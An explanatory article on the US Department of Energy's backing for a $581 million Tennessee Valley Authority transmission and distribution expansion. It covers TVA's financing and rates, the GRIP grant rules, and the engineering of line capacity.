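# The US Department of Energy's support for a $581 million TVA grid expansion

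## What TVA is, and how its power lines are paid for

On October 13, 2026, the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced plans to help the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, pay for 84 transmission and distribution projects in eight states. DOE's release, *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (2026), lists a total of about $581 million, made up of $250 million in federal money and about $331 million from the recipients. DOE had already selected TVA for a grant of the same size, for the same number of projects, in October 2024.

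Congress created TVA in 1933, at President Franklin D. Roosevelt's proposal, to improve navigation on the Tennessee River, control its floods, develop the region's economy and sell electricity. TVA now runs the largest public power system in the country and supplies about 10 million people in most of Tennessee and parts of Alabama, Mississippi, Kentucky, Georgia, North Carolina and Virginia. The Department of Energy's *Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP) Program Projects* lists the grant's states as these seven and Missouri, which is outside TVA's service area. TVA's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to investors, describes a legal boundary called "the fence". With minor exceptions, neither TVA nor the utilities that resell its power may supply customers outside the territory they served on July 1, 1957. Another law prevents federal regulators from ordering TVA to let rivals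 use its lines to sell power inside the fence.

### Money and control

TVA funds its work through sales and borrowing. Congress stopped appropriating money for the power program in 1959 and for TVA's other work, such as river management, in 1999. TVA has no private shareholders and cannot issue stock. In the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026, it took in $14.218 billion and spent $4.927 billion on capital projects, according to EconoTimes' *TVA Posts 56% Net Income Gain as Fiscal 2026 Revenue Climbs 4%* (2026).

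In the first nine months of that year, TVA spent about $3.0 billion on investment. Its operations generated about $1.9 billion in cash, and about $1.0 billion of net new financing covered most of the gap (TVA, 2026). Interest on its debt was $933 million, or roughly nine cents of every dollar of revenue.

The United States does not guarantee that debt. Under the terms of its bonds, TVA repays lenders solely from the net proceeds of its power business. Federal law also caps the bonds at $30 billion, a limit set in 1979, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General. TVA is asking Congress to raise it. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, opposes rushing the increase. Maggie Shober made that case for the group in *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit*, which put the debt at $24 billion at the end of fiscal 2026, $1 billion less than TVA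 had projected. The remaining $6 billion is a little more than one year of capital spending at the 2026 rate, though TVA pays for much of that spending out of revenue. A grant doesn't count toward the limit, which is part of its appeal to a utility with a lot to build.

TVA's board alone sets its power rates, and neither the courts nor any state or other federal agency can review them. An investor-owned utility, by contrast, usually has to persuade a state commission that its costs are reasonable before it can raise prices. The law does require TVA's board to keep rates as low as feasible. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, has only partial authority over TVA. It approves the reliability standards TVA must meet, can order TVA to connect a generator or carry wholesale power, and could review what TVA charges others to use its lines. TVA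 and several large utilities signed a White House pledge to shield ratepayers (anyone who pays an electricity bill) from data center costs. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, noted that the other utilities need their state regulators to go along, while TVA's board can carry out the pledge itself. But no outside body tests the board's figures in a hearing. The radio station WKMS reported in *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* that board members approved the rate for data centers in August 2026 without asking a question.

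TVA's customers have some leverage over it. TVA is mainly a wholesaler, and about 90 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2025 came from 153 local power companies, the city-owned and cooperative utilities that deliver its power to homes and businesses. Memphis and Nashville accounted for 17 percent. Of the 153 companies, 148 have signed agreements that require 20 years' notice to end, in exchange for a 3.1 percent credit on their wholesale bills. They can get out under certain conditions, including if TVA raises rates by more than 10 percent within five fiscal years.

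TVA also sells directly to 62 customers, mostly large industrial sites and federal facilities that need more than 5 megawatts. A new customer of that size, such as a data center or a factory, may buy its power from either TVA or a city utility. A formula in each local power company's contract determines who serves the site by weighing the company's size against the infrastructure TVA would have to build.

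### Lines, substations and power plants

Transmission lines carry bulk power at high voltage from power plants to the places that use it and between neighboring grids. TVA has more than 16,000 miles of them, according to a TVA fact sheet (2024), and its network connects to 13 neighboring systems at 69 points. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter because the loss rises with the square of the current. Near a town, a substation lowers the voltage with transformers and splits the flow among smaller lines. Substations also hold the switches and breakers that cut off a faulty line before the fault spreads. The distribution network, which mostly belongs to the local power companies, carries the electricity the last few miles.

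Power is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power added up over time, so a data center that draws 100 MW all day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh). TVA sold 171.7 billion kilowatt-hours in fiscal 2026, an average of about 19,600 MW.

Lines and substations, however, have to be built for the hour of highest demand in the year rather than for average demand, and that hour is hard to predict. Shober quotes TVA's chief financial officer, Tom Rice, telling the board in November 2026 that the year's highest demand had come in September, which Rice called very unusual. The cost of a line depends on peak demand, but a typical household's bill depends mostly on how many kilowatt-hours it uses, which makes it hard to work out who owes what for the grid.

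A line's capacity to carry power is also separate from a plant's capacity to generate it. Current heats a wire, which makes it stretch and sag, and a wire that sags too far can touch a tree or start a fire. Operators therefore limit how much power each line carries. Suppose a 500 MW plant supplies a region through a line that can carry 300 MW. The region gets 300 MW, and a second plant on the same line would add nothing. If TVA rebuilds the line to carry 800 MW, the region gets the first plant's full 500 MW.

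News reports often confuse grid capacity with generating capacity. KSL's *Energy Department will spend $2B to squeeze more electricity*, a report on SPARK, a 2026 round of federal grants for upgrading existing lines, described the expected 23 GW as enough to power 16 million homes. The lines could supply those homes only if power plants had output to spare. The 2.5 GW in the TVA announcement is also grid capacity, so it cannot be added to the 4,120 MW of new generating plant that TVA (2026) listed in its budget in August, or subtracted from the 11 to 32 GW of additional generation that TVA's long-term plan suggests the region will need by 2040.

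### From a new line to a household bill

Suppose TVA builds a $100 million transmission line. It can pay for the line from current revenue, borrowing, or both. The American Public Power Association reported one bond sale in which TVA raised $1.5 billion for capital projects and refinancing, with ten-year bonds at 4.875 percent. If TVA borrowed the full $100 million at that rate and repaid it in equal yearly installments over 30 years, it would pay about $6.4 million a year.

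The board then includes that sum when it sets rates. TVA totals its operating costs and the principal and interest due on its debt, adds a margin, and sets prices to bring in that amount. This method suits a company that finances itself with debt, but it also puts the risk on customers. As TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations* explains, the law requires TVA to charge enough to cover its debt service, so ratepayers have to repay the loan for a line even if the factory or data center that prompted it never opens.

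Local power companies pay for the lines through their wholesale bills. These include charges for demand (the power a company draws at its busiest times) and energy, a fuel rate that changes monthly, and a "grid access charge" that recovers some of the system's fixed costs. None of the charges is tied to a particular line. Each local power company adds the cost of its own poles, transformers and crews, then bills its customers at retail rates. In almost all cases, its contract with TVA specifies those rates.

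Spread evenly over all the electricity TVA sells, $6.4 million a year would add about 4 cents to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. This estimate leaves out maintenance and TVA's margin, and the actual amount would depend on the class of customer. An amount this small explains why single lines seldom cause public disputes. The same calculation for all of TVA's capital spending in fiscal 2026, most of which is unrelated to this grant, gives about $1.84 a month. Each further year of spending at that rate would add another $1.84 to the monthly bill.

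A local power company that builds a distribution project, such as a substation, recovers the cost directly from its own customers, who may be few. On the same loan terms, a $10 million substation would cost a cooperative with 20,000 customers about $2.70 per customer per month. A federal grant can therefore matter much more to such a utility than to TVA.

### Cost causation

Utilities and regulators commonly start from the principle of cost causation, which holds that customers should pay the costs they cause the power system to incur. TVA invoked this principle when its board changed its wholesale rates in August 2026, saying the aim was to make them "more aligned to cost" and to keep households and manufacturers from subsidizing data centers.

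This is fairly easy for some costs. TVA divides its fuel bill among three groups of customers (households and small businesses, large manufacturers, and other large users) according to how much power each group uses in each hour and what it costs to generate a little more in that hour. It is even easier for a line from a substation to a single factory, since the line was built only to serve that factory.

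The cost of a shared line is harder to assign. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and already carries 90 MW at its peak. A data center asks for 30 MW, and the utility replaces the line with a 200 MW one for $50 million. One can argue that the data center should pay the full $50 million, because the utility would have spent nothing that year without it. One can also divide the cost by use. The data center accounts for 30 of the 120 MW now on the line, so it would pay a quarter, or $12.5 million. But if the old line was 50 years old and due for replacement in three years anyway, the data center only made the replacement earlier and larger. The new line also has 80 MW of spare capacity, which later customers will use even though they didn't cause the upgrade.

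The disagreement is about what "cause" should mean, so measurement alone cannot settle it. Large customers have an interest in defining who benefits as broadly as possible. One data center company told Senate staff that shared upgrades bring a "system benefit which should be shared among all ratepayers", according to Freedom Bunker's *Useless Without Transmission* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge. By the senators' own count, cited in the same post, about a third of the country's transmission equipment and half of its distribution equipment is at or near the end of its useful life, which gives some support to the argument from age. But a cost of 4 cents a month per household is easy to pass to everyone because so few will notice it, and a utility can add such costs many times.

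A federal grant does not follow the principle, because taxpayers across the country, most of whom will never use a TVA line, pay the federal share. Only the rest has to come from electricity bills in the region.

### How a grant becomes money

The public usually hears about the first stage of a grant like this, in which DOE invites applications and selects some of them. DOE then negotiates the budget, list of projects, schedule and conditions with each selected applicant. If they agree, they sign an award agreement, which commits the government to pay its share of eligible costs up to a limit. The recipient then generally does the work, pays for it and sends the bills to DOE, which reimburses the federal portion.

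Press coverage tends to leave out the negotiations between being selected for a grant and receiving the money. In October 2024 the Knoxville television station WBIR reported that TVA "will be receiving" federal funding. In the same report, Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said more precisely that its coalition had been "selected to begin negotiations" with DOE. Slides from the Department of Energy (2024) list TVA among the "selected projects", and the department's list of grants gives the amount TVA could claim as "up to $250 million".

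The wording of the October 2026 release is similarly cautious. It refers to "plans" and, in its subtitle, to an "intention" to support the projects. Its last sentence says the federal funding, the scope and the schedule are subject to signed agreements and to environmental, permitting, regulatory and Tribal reviews.

Even after an agreement is signed, TVA or the local power company has to cover the full cost of the work first and recover the federal share later. The announced federal share is about 43 percent, so a $10 million substation would eventually bring back $4.3 million if every invoice followed that split. If the money is borrowed through TVA's bonds, the loan counts against the $30 billion ceiling in the meantime. If the utility drops a project or fails to document its costs, the federal money for it may never arrive. TVA's Federal Funding Office helps with applications and compliance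 and works with local power companies on both. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, published about a year after the first selection, TVA told investors that it was pursuing various types of funding and that this "does not guarantee that TVA or its partners will receive funds."

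## 2021 to 2024: the grant program and TVA's first selection

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which President Joe Biden signed in November 2021, funds TVA's grant. DOE combined three of the law's grid programs into one, the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships program (GRIP), with $10.5 billion for fiscal years 2022 through 2026. It launched GRIP in August 2022 and opened it to applications that November, according to DOE's *Accomplishments* (2024).

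GRIP makes three types of grant:

| Grant type | Federal money | Who can apply | What the recipient pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Resilience Utility and Industry Grants | $2.5 billion | Grid operators, generators, transmission owners, distribution utilities, fuel suppliers | As much as the grant (small utilities: a third of the grant) |
| Smart Grid Grants | $3 billion | Companies, nonprofits, universities, state and local governments, tribes | At least half the project's cost |
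| Grid Innovation Program | $5 billion | States, tribes, local governments, utility commissions | At least half the project's cost |

*Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP) Round 2 Selections* (Robinson and Horowitz, 2024) lists TVA's project, "Multi Market Interconnection and Resilience", as a Grid Resilience grant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law (BIL)* (2024), which sets out the rules for the round, bars federal agencies and federal corporations from leading applications. The only exception is TVA, which may lead applications for Grid Resilience grants but not for the other two types.

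The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* limits these grants to work that reduces the risk of power lines starting wildfires, or the likelihood and consequences of "disruptive events". It defines these as events in which extreme weather, wildfire or a natural disaster disrupts the grid, makes it unsafe to run or forces a preventive shutoff. The definition does not include growth in demand. A utility may use the money to bury lines, strengthen substations or replace old wires with ones that carry more current, but not to build power plants. Some of the permitted work also adds capacity.

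### Conditions on the money

A utility that sells no more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year has to contribute only a third of the grant amount, so DOE can cover up to three-quarters of the project's cost. The law reserves at least 30 percent of the money for utilities of that size. TVA sells more than 40 times that amount of electricity. At the full matching rate, recipients of a $250 million grant must contribute at least $250 million.

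DOE normally capped Grid Resilience grants at $100 million. It raised the cap to $250 million for projects that covered several utilities' territories and for some that built new transmission lines. TVA applied with local power companies, and DOE selected it for the full $250 million. A grant also cannot exceed what the applicant spent on resilience in the previous three years, so TVA must have reported spending at least that much.

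DOE would consider a new line of 69 kilovolts or more only if it completed a loop, which gives a substation a second source of power, or solved an "N-1 contingency", a case in which the failure of a single piece of equipment would cause trouble elsewhere on the grid. Applicants had to explain why their ordinary planning and investment had not already fixed the problem.

Two more conditions affect electricity bills. A utility cannot charge its customers for the part of a project that the grant pays for, though it can charge them for its own share. The grant must also be supplemental, so applicants had to show that it would fund work they would otherwise not have done, or would have done later or on a smaller scale.

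The effect of the grant on TVA's customers therefore depends on what TVA would have done without it. If TVA was going to rebuild a line in 2035 and the grant brings the work forward to 2028, customers save the federal share of a cost they would have paid anyway. If TVA would never have rebuilt the line, customers get a better grid but pay at least half the cost of a project that would otherwise not have been on their bills. TVA predicted in June 2024 that its projects would reduce power bills, but it did not say how much of the work it had already planned.

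### The first two rounds

In October 2023 DOE selected 58 projects in 44 states for the first round, at a cost of $3.46 billion. DOE's project list shows one grant to a TVA customer, the Electric Power Board of Chattanooga. The grant was for $32.4 million, with an equal match, and covered network upgrades and microgrids (small networks that can keep running when the main grid fails).

DOE opened the second round the following month, with $3.9 billion available. It received 325 applications for more than $30 billion in total. On August 6, 2024, it selected eight Grid Innovation projects for $2.2 billion. On October 18, it selected another 38 projects for nearly $2 billion. Fourteen of these were Grid Resilience projects, which shared $887 million, and TVA's $250 million was 28 percent of that. The first two rounds came to $7.6 billion for 104 projects. DOE expected to open a third in spring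 2025.

### TVA's application

Full Grid Resilience applications were due on April 17, 2024. TVA announced its bid on June 13, according to the American Public Power Association. TVA had joined with 15 local power companies to seek two grants, totaling $350 million, for 141 projects.

The radio station Thunder 1320 reported that TVA expected the projects to increase grid capacity by about 5,500 MW. They included an 800 MW transmission line to another region, which would bring in wind power. TVA also said the grants would "unlock" more than 6 GW of solar power in its interconnection queue, the list of proposed plants waiting to connect to the grid. At the time it had just over 4 GW of solar in service or under construction, so connecting another 6 GW would have more than doubled the total. The grants could pay only for the grid projects. Someone else would have to pay for the solar farms,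 and a developer can still abandon a project after the grid is ready for it.

### The selection in October

On October 13, 2024, Biden went to Florida to survey hurricane damage and announced six of the projects, as Roll Call's *energy grants aim to harden grid against events like helene milton* (2024) reported. The six were worth $612 million and were in states affected by Hurricanes Helene and Milton. TVA's was the largest. Five days later, DOE announced all 38 projects.

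TVA had applied months before Helene struck in late September, so it had not designed its projects in response to the storms. *DOE delivers $2B to expand grid for renewables, extreme weather* (Dabbs, 2024) described severe damage and flooding in North Carolina and Tennessee and mass outages in Florida, but most of TVA's partners are in Mississippi.

TVA named its ten partners in a release that appears in Quad Cities Daily's *TVA, 10 Local Power Companies Selected for $250 Million DOE Grant*. Seven are small city utilities in Mississippi:

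- Aberdeen Public Utilities
- Amory Utilities
- New Albany Light, Gas & Water
- Okolona Electric Department
- Philadelphia Utilities
- Water Valley Electric Department
- City of West Point Electric System

The other three are Athens Utilities Board in Tennessee, Franklin Electric Cooperative in Alabama and Mountain Electric Cooperative, which serves the mountains along the Tennessee-North Carolina border. Memphis and Nashville, TVA's biggest customers, did not take part.

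TVA said the 84 projects would add "up to" 2,400 MW of transmission capacity, while DOE said "over" 2,400 MW. The projects would also create the first tie between TVA and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across a 14-state region to the west. TVA expected the tie to provide up to 800 MW of wind power.

The release promised a 94 percent reduction in "localized outage durations", but TVA gave no starting figure. The word "localized" suggests that the estimate covers only the places where the new equipment would go, not TVA's whole territory.

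TVA also estimated $250 million in economic benefits for 360 disadvantaged communities, and said about half of the project's benefits would go to such communities. If both figures use the same measure, the total benefit is about $500 million, roughly the projects' minimum cost under the matching rule. TVA did not explain its calculation, so the figure is little help in judging whether the projects are worth their price.

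### What changed between June and October

TVA asked for two grants and DOE selected it for one. The smaller package kept the link to another region but lost more than half of the expected grid capacity:

| | June 2024 application | October 2024 selection |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money | $350 million | $250 million |
| Projects | 141 | 84 |
| Local power companies | 15 | 10 |
| Added grid capacity | About 5,500 MW | Up to 2,400 MW |
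| Interregional link | 800 MW | Up to 800 MW |
| Solar power it would help connect | More than 6 GW | "Thousands of megawatts" |
| Disadvantaged communities | Nearly 600 | 360 |
| Jobs | About 800 | About 800 |

Most likely, TVA's coalition submitted one application for $250 million and another for $100 million, and DOE turned down the smaller one. Both amounts match limits in the rules. The $100 million limit applied to a second Grid Resilience application and to a Smart Grid application covering several utilities. One of the local power companies could have led the Smart Grid application. TVA's June announcement did not divide the $350 million between the two grants or name the 15 companies, so there is no public way to identify the 57 missing projects or the five missing partners. DOE gave no reason for leaving them out. Applicants had requested more than seven times the money available,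 so DOE had to turn down most of them.

By TVA's figures, the missing projects would have added about 3,100 MW for $100 million in federal money, or 31 MW per million dollars. The projects DOE selected would add 9.6 MW per million. This comparison is rough, because TVA may have revised its estimates over the summer, and some of the money for the selected projects would go to shortening outages, which may not add capacity. DOE was not required to choose the cheapest capacity, because the law directs it to favor projects that do the most to prevent and limit outages.

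The jobs estimate did not change even though there were 57 fewer projects. Either the remaining projects accounted for nearly all of the construction work, or the estimate was never very precise.

### Why TVA and DOE wanted the projects

TVA emphasized clean energy, with chief executive Lyash calling it "a clean energy leader" and saying the grant would speed up delivery of "affordable, reliable, and carbon-free energy". Union leaders welcomed the selection as good for TVA's unionized workforce. TVA said that 99.7 percent of the jobs would be union construction work and that a third of the workforce would be apprentices.

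These promises closely follow DOE's rules for the round. DOE asked for projects that would help the country move to clean energy, and it required every applicant to submit a Community Benefits Plan covering community and union relations, job quality, diversity, and the Biden administration's Justice40 goal, under which 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal investments should go to disadvantaged communities. DOE allowed 25 pages for the plan, the same as for the technical description. TVA therefore had good reason to stress these subjects, regardless of what its engineers thought most important.

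Environmental groups supported the grant because they expected it to bring more renewable energy. Dave Rogers of the Sierra Club called it "a boon for communities and consumers alike" and urged TVA to expand the grid further. The group's main interest was the western tie, which would let TVA import wind power when its own plants could not meet demand. In a separate statement, the Sierra Club (2024) presented a report by Michael Goggin of the consulting firm Grid Strategies on Winter Storm Elliott, which led TVA to use rolling blackouts in December 2022. Goggin found that better connections to neighboring grids, which had power available, could have reduced or eliminated the need for blackouts. A tie is less useful in a storm that leaves both grids short of power. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which later opposed a quick increase in TVA's debt limit, also welcomed the grant as a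 way to support the region's growth without more fossil fuel.

TVA's other argument was that its region was growing faster than the country. It said the region's population was growing three times as fast as the nation's and cited a University of Tennessee projection of a 22 percent increase by 2050, which works out to about 0.8 percent a year. It also said the region's economy had grown 3 percent in 2023, compared with 2.5 percent nationally.

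TVA did not mention data centers in its June or October announcement. DOE did, but to justify the round as a whole. DOE's timeline describes the October 2023 selections in terms of renewable energy, microgrids and union jobs. By August 2024 DOE was citing demand from manufacturing and data centers, and in October it added electrification, such as the switch to electric cars and heating. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm told reporters that the October 2024 projects were "meeting rising energy demand including from data centers". DOE's description of TVA's project, reproduced in T&D World's *DOE Announces Additional $2 Billion To Protect The Grid Against Growing Threats* (2024), covers grid capacity, solar, outages, the western tie and disadvantaged communities.

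So data centers had no part in the public case for this grant. They may still have influenced TVA's plans, since "sustained growth" can include them and an applicant for a grant meant to protect the grid from bad weather had little reason to mention them.

DOE has since changed how it describes the October 2024 round. At the time, it attributed growing demand to manufacturing, data centers and electrification. Its GRIP page now lists manufacturing, data centers and "expanding artificial intelligence and cloud-ready approaches." The AI wording is not in the 2024 announcement, though someone who reads only the current page could conclude that DOE chose these projects partly to serve AI.

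TVA's *About the Federal Funding Office (FFO)* later said the office had "successfully secured" the grant in 2024, but negotiations had not begun when DOE selected the project. DOE said they would start immediately, according to S&P Global's *US DOE announces $2B for projects, expected to boost grid capacity* (2024). TVA had some grounds for confidence, since DOE had issued 54 of the 58 first-round awards within about a year of selecting them. However, DOE's schedule put the second-round negotiations in the winter of 2024–25, and Donald Trump succeeded Biden as president on January 20, 2025.

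## What the 84 projects would build, and how new lines add capacity

DOE and TVA have described the 84 projects only in outline. The most detailed account is DOE's description of six Southeast grants, including TVA's. DOE lists high-capacity wires and controls for local power companies, "self-healing" devices that restore service automatically, quicker dispatch of repair crews, and lines to build, rebuild or rewire, but does not specify which of these TVA would do. Robinson and Horowitz cautioned that the information on all the selected projects came from applications and was not final.

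The announcements do not list the 84 projects or give the locations of the lines, their voltages, the route of the tie to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), or the split of money between transmission and distribution. At $581 million in total, the average project would cost about $6.9 million, so many are probably small. According to T&D World, the 38 grants that DOE announced in October 2024, including TVA's, would upgrade a little over 950 miles of transmission. TVA's part must be smaller than that, which makes it a small fraction of TVA's network.

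Federal law requires TVA to study the environmental effects of a project before deciding to build it. TVA's *Environmental Reviews*, a list of these studies, has more than 20 entries for lines and substations, but none has the grant's name in its title. The entries do show what this kind of work involves in the same region:

- In Yalobusha County, Mississippi, TVA plans a 16.9-mile line at 161 kilovolts (kV) on a strip of land 100 feet wide, according to TVA's *North Oakland-Coffeeville 161-kV Transmission Line Project* (2025). Water Valley, one of the grant's partners, is in the same county, but the line would improve supply in an area that a different utility serves.
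- Farther east, TVA's *Starkville and East Mississippi Area Power Improvement Project* (2025) covers two lines with a total length of 52.2 miles. TVA would acquire rights to about 268 acres of new land and use another 363 acres that it already has rights to.
- In Tennessee, TVA's *Bristol, Tennessee Area Power Improvement Project Final Environmental Assessment* (2024) describes two separate lines to one new city substation, so that the substation can stay in service if either line fails.

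Local power companies have released little about their own parts of the expansion. The City of Athens, Tennessee (2025) reported that its utility, another partner, would issue $4 million in bonds for work that includes rebuilding its Englewood substation. The bonds may be unrelated to the grant, although a utility can use bonds to pay for work until DOE reimburses it.

### What limits a line

A transmission line normally carries alternating current in three wires, with the current in each wire a third of a cycle behind the last. The power it carries is:

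P = √3 × V × I × power factor

V is the voltage between any two of the wires, and I is the current in each wire. The power factor is at most one and falls as the current and voltage get out of step. The √3 appears because each wire's voltage to ground is V/√3, so the three wires together carry 3 × V/√3 × I, or √3 × V × I.

Most lines in TVA's list of reviews run at 161 kV. At 1,000 amperes and a power factor of one, such a line carries 1.732 × 161,000 × 1,000 watts, or about 279 MW. At a power factor of 0.95, it carries 265 MW. The table compares this line with two others, assuming each is 17 miles long and each wire has a resistance of 0.12 ohms per mile.

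| Voltage | Current in each wire | Power carried | Power lost as heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 kV | 1,000 amperes | 279 MW | 6 MW |
| 161 kV | 2,000 amperes | 558 MW | 24 MW |
| 345 kV | 1,000 amperes | 598 MW | 6 MW |

Raising the voltage avoids the extra heat of a larger current, but it requires taller towers, wider spacing and new transformers.

Heat usually limits how much power a short line can carry. The wire warms until it loses heat to the air as fast as it gains heat from the current and the sun. Utilities have traditionally set a line's rating for a hot day with little wind, so on most days the wire could safely carry more. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, quoted by KSL, described using optical fibers already in the lines to track temperature and wind, so that operators can send more power when conditions allow. Heat-limited lines can carry more power in cold weather, which helps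 a region whose demand can peak in winter.

Voltage matters more on longer lines. The more power a line carries, the more the voltage tends to drop by the far end. If it drops too low, motors slow down and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further and can black out an area. A utility can often fix this by installing capacitors (devices that support the voltage) at a substation, without replacing the wires.

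On very long lines, the limit is often stability. The generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and power flows along a line when the generators at one end run slightly ahead of those at the other. If the gap grows too large, the generators fall out of step and protective equipment disconnects them. With the same voltage V at both ends, a line can carry at most roughly V²/X before this happens, where X is its reactance, the opposition of its magnetic field to alternating current. At a typical 0.8 ohms per mile, a 100-mile line at 161 kV can carry at most about 324 MW, and operators have to stay well below that. Rewiring the line to carry 558 MW would be largely wasted, because new wires on the same towers barely change the reactance. For a 17-mile line, the stability limit is about 1,900 MW, so heat limits it first.

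A line's capacity depends on its length and use, which also explains why two SPP documents disagree. In one, SPP says a 765 kV line can carry as much power as six 345 kV lines, while SPP (2025) puts it at four. At equal current, the ratio would be only 2.2. If stability sets the limit, capacity rises with the square of the voltage, and the ratio is 4.9.

Operators must also run the grid so that it survives the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. Suppose two identical 279 MW lines are the only supply to a city. Together they could carry 558 MW, but if one failed at that load, the other would have to carry twice its rating. The city can therefore count on about 279 MW. A third identical line would double that to 558 MW.

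TVA says winter demand around Pigeon Forge, Tennessee, had outgrown what the substations could supply after a single failure. The North Gatlinburg substation was the backup for a transformer at Pigeon Forge, but it too would have been overloaded during heavy demand. The local utility proposed a new substation, and TVA would build a line to it from an existing one.

### Advanced conductors and the 250 percent claim

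Reconductoring means replacing the wires on an existing line with ones that carry more current. DOE argues that this uses land the utility already controls and avoids the decades that a new transmission corridor can take, according to PV Tech's *US DOE puts US$5.25 billion towards 23GW of grid improvements*.

An ordinary transmission wire has aluminum strands around a steel core. The aluminum carries most of the current and the steel holds much of the weight. Both expand as they heat up, so utilities often limit the wire's temperature to between 75 and 100°C to control sag. Many advanced conductors have a core of carbon fiber or another composite instead. This core is lighter than steel and expands much less, which leaves room for more aluminum and lets the wire run at up to about 180°C.

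A wire loses heat approximately in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. On a 40°C day, a wire at 75°C is 35 degrees hotter than the air and a wire at 180°C is 140 degrees hotter, so the second can shed about four times as much heat. The heat generated in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the hotter wire can carry about twice the current. Aluminum resists current more when it is hot, but the extra aluminum makes up for some of that. By this rough calculation, the capacity of the 161 kV line above would rise from 279 MW to about 558 MW.

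TVA claimed a larger increase than this when it applied for the grant. Its announcement, in T&D World's *TVA, Partners Seek $350 Million in DOE Grants to Strengthen Grid* (2024), said new lines with advanced conductors would raise capacity "by 250%". Taken literally, that is 3.5 times the original capacity, or 976 MW on the example line. Carrying that much power, the same wire would produce about 12 times as much heat, far more than a change of material can handle. TVA may have meant that capacity would rise *to* 250 percent of the original, or 697 MW. That would produce about six times the heat, which is near the limit of what the best wires could handle if they also had much lower resistance.

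A line could reach the literal figure if its old wires were very thin, or if its towers were so low that its rating was far below what the wires could stand. TVA could also rebuild a line at a higher voltage. Going from 69 kV to 161 kV would multiply capacity by 2.3, and a 50 percent increase in current would bring the total to 3.5 times the original. But that means building a new line in an old location, which costs much more than replacing the wires. TVA did not give the starting capacity or name a line, and it dropped the figure from its October 2024 release. It is more reasonable to expect reconductoring alone to double a line's capacity.

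New wires can double a line's capacity only if the equipment at each end can handle the extra current. If the wires can carry 2,000 amperes but a circuit breaker can handle only 1,200, the line is limited to 1,200. Crews also have to take most lines out of service to replace the wires, so a utility needs another way to supply the area while they work.

### What 2.5 GW of grid capacity means

In 2024, DOE said the projects would add more than 2,400 MW of grid capacity, and in October 2026 it put the figure at about 2,500 MW, according to T&D World's *DOE Announces $250 Million for TVA Transmission and Distribution Projects*. Neither DOE nor TVA has explained how it calculated these figures. The simplest method is to add up the increase in every line's rating, but that sum can be much larger than the extra power the grid could deliver.

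Suppose power reaches a town through three lines in a row, each rated at 100 MW. A utility rebuilds two of them to carry 300 MW each. This adds 400 MW of line ratings, but the town still gets only 100 MW because all the power has to pass through the third line. If the utility rebuilds that line to 300 MW too, it will have added 600 MW of ratings in total, and the town can receive 200 MW more than before.

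Adding the ratings of parallel lines can also mislead, because power divides between them according to their reactance, not their ratings. If two 300 MW lines connect the same places and one is twice as long as the other, the shorter line has half the reactance and carries two-thirds of the power. It reaches its limit when the total is 450 MW, while the longer line carries only 150 MW. If the grid also has to survive the loss of either line, the pair can carry only 300 MW.

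The 2.5 GW could be a sum of ratings, the increase in how much power TVA can move between areas, or the amount of new generation the grid could accept. These figures can differ by a factor of two or more for the same set of projects. DOE's totals for the whole round are also unclear. Robinson and Horowitz reported 20 GW of "expanded grid capacity and new resources", which appears to mix the capacity of lines with the output of plants or batteries.

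It is also unclear whether the 2,400 MW included the 800 MW western tie. If it did, the other 83 projects would add 1,600 MW, an average of 19 MW each, compared with 29 MW each if it did not. Either average is about a tenth or less of what one 161 kV line can carry, which suggests that most of the projects are local improvements or add no capacity.

The figure therefore gives a rough idea of how much work TVA plans. It does not show that the grid could deliver another 2.5 GW at one time, or that any particular town could connect a 300 MW factory. Finding that out would take a study of the lines around the site. ACORE (2025), a renewable energy trade group whose members would gain from more transmission, criticized TVA's long-term planning for treating the region as a "copper sheet", a grid on which power can flow anywhere without limit. A plan that does this can't show where the bottlenecks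 are.

TVA's promise to help connect solar farms depends on the same local details. Before connecting a plant, TVA studies the effect on its own transmission system. TVA's *Interconnection System Impact Study* (2023) examines whether a 120 MW solar and battery plant in Graves County, Kentucky, would harm the system and which upgrades would prevent that. The 67.5 MW plant proposed in TVA's *Trifecta Red Hills I Solar Project* (2026) involves upgrading 10.5 miles of line. A single upgrade can allow several plants to connect if the same grid constraint is delaying them all. The consulting firm Grid Strategies (2024) recommended that TVA plan high-capacity lines at least 20 years ahead, before developers apply to connect particular plants.

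### The tie to the Southwest Power Pool

TVA can already get power from SPP through the grids between them, but it has to arrange transmission across those grids, which may have no spare capacity in bad weather. A direct tie would give it another path. To send TVA 300 MW, plants in SPP would generate 300 MW more than SPP's customers were using, while TVA generated 300 MW less than its customers needed. Some of the power would still flow through neighboring grids, because alternating current spreads over every available path.

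Missouri is probably on the grant's list of states because of the tie, since the state borders TVA's territory and SPP operates in part of it. The tie's voltage isn't public, but carrying 800 MW takes almost 2,900 amperes at 161 kV, about 1,340 at 345 kV and about 920 at 500 kV. TVA would most likely need either one line at 345 kV or more, or several lines at lower voltage.

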